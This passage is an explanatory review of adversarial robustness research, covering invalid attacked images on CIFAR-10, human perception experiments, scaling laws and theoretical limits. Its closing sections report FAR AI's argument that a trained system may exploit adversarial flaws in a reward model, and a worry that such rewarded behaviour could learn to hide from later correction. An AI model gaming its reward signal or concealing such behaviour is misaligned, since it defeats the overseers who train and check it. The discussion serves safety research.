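The count of 727 invalid images could be too low, because two lucky guesses are enough to make an image valid. It could also be too high, because the rule ignores whether people recognised the original photograph. An image that was unclear before the attack can therefore count as invalid even if the attack did little to it.

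Invalid images can also arise during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the ten-step PGD attack used in training. Its label is still "horse", so adversarial training would push the network towards an answer that many people would not give. They suggest removing such images from the training data, but their evidence on this is preliminary, and they don't measure how common they are.

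### A benchmark without the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images and recalculated the scores on the remaining 9,273. The human row is again based on the assumption that people would correctly classify every image that the model classified correctly.

| | All images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| The 73.71% model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average of the three participants | 90.46% | 96.46% |

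Removing images that people failed to recognise necessarily raises the human score. It also raises the model's score, because the model misclassified all 727 of them. The gap between the two scores stays at about 17 points.

The correction may overstate the model's accuracy. AutoAttack searches for a perturbation that fools the model, without checking whether people can still see the original class. A less damaging perturbation of the same photograph might also have fooled the model. If one existed for each of the 727 photographs, the model's accuracy against valid attacks would still be 73.71%. If none existed, the model would be robust on those photographs and its accuracy would be 80.98%. The corrected score of 79.49% is near the upper end of this range.

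Deleting the same 727 photographs from the tests of other models would also be unfair. They became invalid under an attack on one network, and an attack on another would change them differently. A sound correction would have to check the attacked images separately for each model or use an attack that preserves each image's class. Bartoldson and colleagues call for the second.

### An attack aimed at the network

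The participants classified images that AutoAttack had perturbed to fool the WideResNet, not to fool people. An attack designed for human vision would probably cause more mistakes, so 90% is better read as an upper bound on human robust accuracy at this perturbation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, where they say their numbers measure how visible the correct classes still are, not how well people would do if they were attacked themselves.

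The same caution applies to the comparison with the model, because the 2,629 images are only those the network got wrong. It therefore scores 0% on them, and people cannot score lower. If someone could compute an attack on a person and show the resulting images to the network, the network would probably score higher than the person.

### Attacks on ordinary networks

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so most human experiments test whether perturbations that fool one or more networks also affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten ordinary convolutional networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the outer parts of the image, much as the human eye does.

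Their perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 levels, four times the CIFAR-10 budget. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The short display made people misclassify some clean images too, so that small effects could be measured.

A perturbation can cause mistakes simply by making a picture less clear. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, so that it kept nearly the same statistical properties but no longer lined up with the object. The table gives the number of participants who were less accurate with the real perturbation than in each of the other conditions. Some people took part in more than one group.

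| Classes | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Across all trials, the real perturbation caused clearly more mistakes than the flipped one for pets and vegetables. For spiders and snakes, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

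Elsayed and colleagues also tested people on photographs that belonged to neither class, such as an airplane shown to someone choosing between cat and dog. They perturbed these images by up to 40 levels towards one of the two answers, and people in all three groups chose that answer more often than chance. The perturbations therefore made the pictures slightly more like the target class, rather than only hiding the object.

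However, the effect was small and depended on speed. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original class. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, including Elsayed, also report an influence on people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). Influencing people's choices is a much weaker effect than changing what they see, and the results from ordinary networks leave a large gap between human and machine robustness.

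### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

People are much more vulnerable to attacks designed against adversarially trained networks than to attacks designed against ordinarily trained ones. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared a ResNet-50 with ordinary training to three versions adversarially trained with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The budgets apply to ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

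For each version, Gaziv and colleagues computed perturbations of up to a chosen length and showed the perturbed images to 119 people online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories with no time limit. The researchers also used pictures of plain circles and triangles to measure how often each person answered carelessly, and corrected the results for it.

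At a budget of 30, attacks on the ordinary network barely affected how people classified the images. When attacks of the same size targeted the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Random perturbations of the same size don't impair human recognition, so the errors were caused by the direction of the change rather than its size.

Gaziv and colleagues also perturbed each photograph towards a chosen one of the other eight categories, and people named that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the total change, had almost no effect. The targeted attack worked about as well on pictures collected from the internet and social media (55%), so it doesn't depend on the photographs in ImageNet.

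The short display doesn't explain these results, though it may explain those of Elsayed and colleagues. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. The participants in the CIFAR-10 study had even more time and still failed on many images.

The budget of 30 is large, though, at about five times the maximum Euclidean length of 6.1 that the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows. Spread evenly over a photograph of this size, it changes every colour value by about 20 levels. So the 90% result does not mean that people would fail on most images in the standard ImageNet test. Bartoldson and colleagues did find invalid images at 8 levels, but on CIFAR-10, where a whole animal may cover only a few hundred pixels and a small change can remove an important detail.

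The experiment also compares people and networks more fairly than the CIFAR-10 study does. Gaziv and colleagues showed the attacked images to a second network that, like the people, was not the direct target of the attack. It had the same architecture and training as the targeted network but different initial weights. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as long to cause as many mistakes in people as in the second network. Even this may overstate the human advantage, because two networks of the same kind are likely to share weaknesses that people don't have.

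Attacks did not become steadily more effective on people as the adversarial training budget increased. At the same perturbation length, attacks made on the network trained at a budget of 3 had stronger effects than those made on the networks trained at 1 or 10. The contrast with ordinary networks still matters for CIFAR-10, because if a network ignores changes that people can't see, the attacker has to alter features that people use too. The number of invalid images may therefore grow as networks become more robust, so a count made on one model may not hold for a more robust one.

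In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed a method for directly attacking activity in primate brains. They report that neurons in the visual system are about as susceptible to adversarial perturbations as adversarially trained networks are. This is the nearest thing to a worst-case test of biological vision, but it measures neural responses, not recognition. Many neurons contribute to recognising an object, so a large change in one neuron's response does not mean that the animal would mistake a dog for a cat.

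### Visible masks

People have a clearer advantage over ordinary networks when the change to the image is large and obvious. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli and colleagues covered photographs with semi-transparent geometric patterns and asked six people to sort them into ten classes without a time limit. Each person saw 25 photographs at each opacity level, on a scale from 0 (no pattern) to 255 (fully opaque).

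| Opacity | People | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained on masks | DINOv2-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 89.3% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 52.1% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 26.2% | 87.2% | 86.5% |

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people consistently did better than all the models, but their figures support this only at the highest opacity. The network trained on masks and DINOv2-B were both slightly ahead of people at an opacity of 64, and the mask-trained network was still ahead at 96. With about 150 human answers at each level, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. People's six-point lead at 128 is more convincing, though it also rests on few photographs.

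These masks are a poor test of adversarial robustness in the usual sense, because they are not gradient-based attacks within a small perturbation budget. But they show that people can still recognise objects after changes that make an ordinary network fail, and that training a network on similar masks closes most of the gap.

### Could a classifier do better than people?

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude from their results that perfect robustness at 8/255 is impossible. Whether they are right depends partly on how much images of different classes differ. Perfect robustness requires any two such images to differ by more than 16 levels, twice the budget, in at least one colour value. Otherwise, an attacker can turn both into the same image without exceeding the budget.

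Overlaps should be rare on CIFAR-10. Two photographs whose perturbations overlap are at most 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Prach and Lampert's estimates imply that a photograph's nearest neighbour in the training set is typically more than twice that far away. For ImageNet, Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two photographs at about 130, while two that an attacker could make identical at 4/255 are at most about 12 apart. These are typical distances, not the smallest, so they can't rule out a few overlapping pairs with different labels.

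If the classes in a test set do not overlap, a perfectly robust classifier for that set exists. One example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each attacked image the label of the closest original test photograph, with distance measured by the largest difference in any colour value. This rule is useless in practice because it needs the correct labels in advance. It would also label the deceptive picture of a dog "horse", because the picture started as a photograph of a horse, and the benchmark would count that as correct even though people would disagree.

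Invalid images therefore limit only classifiers that classify images the way people do. Such a classifier would fail on the 727 invalid images, apart from a few lucky guesses, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could be at most about 93%. An attack designed for it could find more invalid images and lower that limit. The exact limit depends on the judgements of three people and GPT-4, but the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues make it likely that such a limit exists.

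The similarity of the two figures supports the scaling law less than it seems to. The fitted limit of 89.8% is for an ideal network, whereas 90.46% is an estimate of how well people recognise images that fooled one existing network. The human figure would be several points lower if people made ordinary mistakes on the other 7,371 images, and the second fitted formula gives a limit of 86.8% for the network. Since both figures depend this much on the assumptions behind them, their agreement to within one point may well be a coincidence.

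## What the gap between models and people shows

On CIFAR-10, the best WideResNet scores about 17 points below people on the same attacked images. Networks may have too few training examples or learn too little from each one. Robust classification may need more computation or larger networks than anyone has used. Part of the gap may also come from the test itself. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different learning curves.

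### Too few examples

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* observes that ordinary classifiers generalise well from existing datasets and that small perturbations hardly affect human vision. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists, which is evidence against the idea that accuracy and robustness must conflict. But these observations don't show that a learner could find such a classifier with a dataset of ordinary size. Prach and Lampert offer their hypercube problem as a counterexample, because a perfectly robust rule exists there but takes exponentially many examples to learn.

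If networks mainly lack examples, adding photographs should raise robust accuracy on test images, and changing the network alone should make little difference. Two results are consistent with this: robust accuracy rises with the size of the CIFAR-10 subset used for training, and networks fit their training images robustly almost perfectly. Prach and Lampert also cite an earlier comparison of 1-Lipschitz networks, in which designs with very different memory and computing needs reached similar robust accuracy. They think this points to a more fundamental barrier than the choice of design.

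Generated images improve robust accuracy even though the generators learned from the same 50,000 original photographs, which is harder to explain by a shortage of photographs alone. Part of the original shortfall came from poor use of those photographs, though new ones might still help.

### Learning too little from each example

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude from their compute estimates that real progress requires more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, not just more scale. Debenedetti and colleagues earlier drew a similar conclusion from their flatter curve. If they are right, robust accuracy should keep rising slowly with data for any one method, and a better method should raise accuracy at every dataset size.

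Better methods have raised the curve by very different amounts. Generated images added more than ten points, while changes to the architecture have usually added less. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Peng and colleagues raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07% by modifying the WideResNet. A later vision transformer beat the WideResNet formula's prediction by almost three points. No method has yet brought human performance within practical reach, so it remains unproven that better algorithms can close the gap.

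Slow, steady gains from more data could mean that a method learns inefficiently or that it has too few examples, and the learning curve of a single method can't show which is the cause. The clearest evidence would be a method that reached human performance from the original 50,000 photographs, which would show that they were enough. A proof that no method could do this would show that more were needed. Neither exists for photographs, and the existing lower bounds on the number of examples needed concern artificial distributions.

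*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models also need more than scale to be robust. A small model with adversarial training was more robust than a large model without it. Eight rounds of adversarial training also made a model with 17.6 million weights more robust than four rounds made one with 44.7 million, using slightly less compute. Without adversarial training, the effect of size was hard to separate from chance, because starting from a different late checkpoint of the same pretraining run, or from a different random seed, changed robustness by at least as much as a tenfold increase in size did.

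### Too much computation

A learner could have enough examples to identify a robust classifier and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn make this argument in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2019). They prove that for many problems where a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find it if the algorithm can run for an exponentially long time. They also construct problems where an accurate classifier is easy to learn but no efficient algorithm can learn a robust one.

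Suppose, for example, that the hypercube has 200 coordinates instead of 22, and that a cryptographic function with a secret 128-bit key determines the class of each corner. To anyone without the key, the classes look random. Each labelled corner rules out about half of the wrong keys, so 140 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. A learner that found it would have a perfectly robust classifier that is fast to run. But there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years. If the cryptography is sound, no practical learner can do noticeably better than guessing on new corners, even with millions of examples. On clean inputs, it can still read the class from the tiny extra coordinate.

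In the original hypercube, the examples contained too little information. Here, a short key describes the whole function, and the difficulty is finding it. These two obstacles can be hard to separate in practice because, as Prach and Lampert point out, a learner that needs exponentially many examples also needs exponential computation to use them.

One of the constructions by Bubeck and colleagues relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. Another applies to algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, as gradient-based training roughly does. Neither shows that natural images contain anything like a secret key. If they did, robust accuracy should stay near chance however much data the learner had. Measured robust accuracy rises steadily with more data, which is evidence against the extreme form of this explanation. In a milder form, some robust features would be easy to find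 and others practically impossible, which could produce a curve that rises and then levels off.

Human vision is also evidence against the extreme version. Brains have limited computing power too, so people could not have solved an intractable learning problem during their lifetimes. Evolution could have supplied part of the solution, but its search was also limited.

### Networks that are too small

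In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting data smoothly takes many more weights than just fitting it. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. For n training examples in d dimensions and a network with p weights, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1, they show that

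$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A network can fit n labels with about n weights, but to do so with a small L it needs about nd.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability that such a function matches the random noise in n labels is therefore tiny, roughly e^{−nd/L²}, ignoring constants. A network with p weights can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For at least one of them to match the noise, p has to be at least about nd/L².

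The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the network fits them more closely than a correct rule could, and that the weights are not extremely large. The result is a condition on fitting the training data, so meeting it does not guarantee robustness on test images.

The formula's result for CIFAR-10 depends on how one counts dimensions. For 50,000 images with 3,072 colour values each, nd is about 154 million, which is less than the 366 million weights of the 73.71% model. If d is instead the intrinsic dimension, which Prach and Lampert estimated at about 28, nd is only 1.4 million. For 300 million generated images, the two counts give about 920 billion and 8.4 billion, both far more than the number of weights in any network in these experiments. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because the theorem's constants are unknown for real images.

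If network size is the limit, a fixed network should stop improving once the dataset is too large for it, while a larger one should continue. Size doesn't seem to be the main problem with 50,000 photographs, since Prach and Lampert's networks could fit them robustly. It is a more plausible limit for very large datasets, since WRN-28-10 gained almost nothing when the pool of generated images grew from 20 to 50 million, and Bartoldson and colleagues' smallest networks did worse on large datasets than their formula predicted.

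According to the scaling law, network size and dataset size should also grow at nearly the same rate, as the theorem would suggest for a fixed level of smoothness. This is weak support, however, because Hoffmann and colleagues found the same proportion for language models trained without adversarial attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained their networks on almost every image only once, so the networks had little chance to fit the noise in individual labels.

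### A flawed test

Some attacked images no longer show their original class, so part of the measured error may not reflect a failure of the network. Bartoldson and colleagues count such images as about 28% of their best model's errors. They also cite earlier criticism that limits on pixel changes are a poor measure of whether two images look alike to people.

This explanation predicts that the curve will level off below 100%, once the model gets only invalid images wrong. It doesn't explain why the curve is already rising so slowly at 74%, when most of the images the model gets wrong still show the right class. It also doesn't explain why models do worse than people, since the gap is about as wide without the invalid images.

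This explanation has not been properly tested, because no one has plotted robust accuracy against dataset size using only valid attacks. If such a curve tended to 100%, invalid images would explain the limit.

### What people have that networks lack

People may be robust for reasons that have little to do with the number of images they have seen, so human robustness does not show that more data would make networks robust.

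A rough calculation gives no clear reason to think that people are more robust than models because they have seen more images. A person who is awake for 14 hours a day and moves their eyes three times a second has had about 550 million glances at the world by the age of ten, close to the 500 million images that the 73.71% model processed in training. Neither count is a good measure of information, because successive glances often show the same scene, but each contains far more detail than a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels.

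People and networks differ more obviously in the kind of experience they learn from. A child sees objects move, turn and disappear behind other things, can pick them up, and hears the names of only a few of them. Most networks in these experiments learned from separate, labelled pictures. Adversarially trained networks also become robust by practising on attacked images, which people don't do. Ordinary training on about a billion photographs gave networks little or no extra resistance to PGD, so a large number of unmodified images isn't enough by itself.

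People also start with an evolved visual system that may ignore some of the patterns attacks exploit. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Subramanian and colleagues on spatial frequencies, which describe how coarse or fine the patterns in an image are. People rely on only a subset of the frequencies that networks use, so an attacker can change patterns that affect a network but not a person. If this difference is important, building the same restriction into a network might improve robustness more than adding images.

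People may also be less robust than they appear. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, raises this possibility in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Human adversarial examples may exist but be hard to find, because experiments on people are expensive and brains are harder to inspect than networks. FAR AI also points out that people sometimes fall victim to extreme manipulation by others, as some cult members do. This differs from misreading an altered photograph, but it shows that human intelligence doesn't protect against every attack.

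### Why the gap matters for AI safety

FAR AI is concerned less with image classification than with plans for making advanced AI safe, many of which use one machine-learning system to train or check another. The essay calls the system that acts in the world the main system and the one that trains or checks it the helper. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the helper is a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. The main system learns to give answers that the reward model rates highly. If the reward model has adversarial examples, training may find them, and the main system then learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of doing what people want.

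The danger depends on whether the main system has both the means and an incentive to exploit the helper. FAR AI considers the risk high when the helper provides the training signal, and lower when the main system only imitates human behaviour or the helper only inspects a finished system. FAR AI presents these ratings as subjective.

FAR AI argues against expecting more capable systems to become robust without special effort. Its example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. Researchers, including members of FAR AI, trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used for KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Letting KataGo search further through possible future moves helped, but the opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Go is a revealing test because KataGo's whole purpose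 is to resist an opponent. But Go is a narrow game, and FAR AI acknowledges that the result may not carry over to more general systems.

The essay proposes comparing the scaling law for robustness with the one for ordinary performance. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap will widen as systems grow. If it improves at a similar rate, the gap may stay about the same, and if it improves faster, the gap may close.

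The table makes a rough comparison using later image results. It gives error rates on clean and attacked images for pairs of adversarially trained networks. The ImageNet pair is ViT-H/14 trained on ImageNet-1K and the same architecture trained on the largest web collection. The CIFAR-10 pair is WideResNet-82-8 and the 73.71% model of Bartoldson and colleagues. The percentage reductions are calculated from the error rates.

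| Pair | Clean error | Reduction | Error under attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 23.5% to 16.7% | 29% | 45.1% to 31.8% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6.9% to 6.3% | 8% | 28.4% to 26.3% | 7% |

In both pairs, scale reduced clean and robust error by almost the same proportion. But the difference between clean and robust accuracy shrank from 21.6 to 15.1 percentage points on ImageNet and from 21.5 to 20.0 on CIFAR-10. Whether the gap is closing therefore depends on the measure. Two pairs also can't establish a trend. The best ordinary networks, which set the standard for capability, have higher clean accuracy than these robust ones.

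Robust accuracy has improved faster since FAR AI's 2023 essay than the essay's examples suggest. The essay gave 43% for a leading ImageNet defence at 4/255. Adversarial training on web photographs has since reached 71%, although the two tests may not be identical. But this progress is against one narrow type of attack. Real attackers can also rotate objects, add visible stickers or choose unusual photographs, and FAR AI cites evidence that increasing resistance to one type of change can reduce resistance to another.

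### A scaling law for network size

In 2023, FAR AI knew of no quantitative scaling law for robustness. Ethan Caballero, first author of *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), replied in the comments that appendix A.15 of his paper contained one. A FAR AI writer asked how low the error rate might fall in the next five to ten years as computing power grows, and whether the networks were adversarially trained. Caballero confirmed that they were trained against a 30-step PGD attack and tested against a 20-step attack.

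The figure can't answer the question about future error rates. Its horizontal axis shows the computation needed to run a network once on an input, which is a measure of network size. It shows neither the number of training images nor the computation used for training. (The appendix numbers differ between versions. In the longer version, A.15 covers language tasks, and the figure with the data and attack settings that Caballero described is in A.19.)

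Xie and Yuille (2020) made networks deeper and found that robust accuracy rose while clean accuracy changed little. Caballero and his colleagues fitted a curve to these measurements that predicts the error of larger networks from that of smaller ones. These results are evidence that larger networks help adversarial training, but they don't show whether more data would.

Their formula is still useful for thinking about data, because it allows the slope of a learning curve to change. With one change of slope, or break, it is

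$$y=a+b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}$$

Here y is the error and x can be the number of training examples. When x is much smaller than d₁, y − a falls as a power law in x with exponent c₀. When x is much larger than d₁, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. How gradually the exponent changes depends on f₁.

A break, or sudden change in the trend, can make a forecast from smaller datasets wrong. When a small network learned to add four-digit numbers, its error started to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports accurate forecasts only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noise-free simulation, the fit needed data up to about 415 examples, so nobody could have predicted the improvement from smaller datasets alone.

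Robust accuracy could have a similar break at dataset sizes that no one has tried, which would make current forecasts too pessimistic. The slope could also flatten. The published CIFAR-10 runs show no sign of a sudden improvement, and one isn't likely just because it is possible. But the possibility is another reason to treat forecasts far beyond the data, such as the estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs for human performance, as uncertain.

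### Whether slow improvement is enough

Safety may not require eliminating adversarial examples. FAR AI defines the problem as solved once attackers can't practically exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. In one of its examples, misleading stickers on road signs make a self-driving car circle the block instead of reaching its destination, which is a nuisance but hurts nobody as long as the car still avoids crashes.

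A commenter on the essay went further and argued that reward models need only limited robustness. People keep rating the main system's newest answers as it learns, so if it starts exploiting a mistake in the reward model, they can see the resulting answers and correct the mistake through their ratings. The reward model therefore only has to be accurate on the kinds of answers the main system currently gives, not on every possible input. Developers also usually penalise the main system for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits how hard it can search for mistakes. In this account, poor robustness mainly means that training needs more human ratings, and larger models have so far tended to need fewer.

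A FAR AI writer accepted much of this but questioned how many ratings would be needed. The number may be manageable if each correction fixes a whole class of mistakes. But if people have to correct almost every adversarial example separately, the number could grow exponentially, and the reward model would save hardly any work. This is the same sample complexity problem, with human ratings instead of labelled photographs.

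The commenter and the FAR AI writer also disagreed about the harm from mistakes that people correct late. The commenter expected these mistakes to make a system less useful, which would give companies a strong commercial reason to fix them early. The FAR AI writer worried that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily could strengthen a part of the system that works against people's interests. Later corrections might remove that part or teach it to hide.

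Experiments on language classifiers offer some support to both sides. Howe, Zajac and colleagues trained models against random additions to the text, then tested them with a stronger attack that uses gradients to choose the additions. After four rounds of training, the stronger attack succeeded less than 25% of the time against models with over 100 million weights, while against smaller models it still succeeded around 70% of the time or more after ten rounds. The large models could therefore generalise from corrected examples to an attack they had not seen. But in their later experiments, training on text added at the end of the input did not reliably protect any model against text added at the beginning.

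The FAR AI writer suggested a procedure that might make slow improvement safer. Developers would train the main system for a while, collect human ratings of its answers and use them to update the reward model. They would then return the main system to its earlier state and retrain it with the improved reward model. Mistakes that people notice would never influence the final system, so the reward model would only have to avoid being fooled repeatedly in the same way. The procedure would need more ratings and computation than ordinary training, and the writer proposed using the extra ratings and computation to measure how serious the lack of robustness is.
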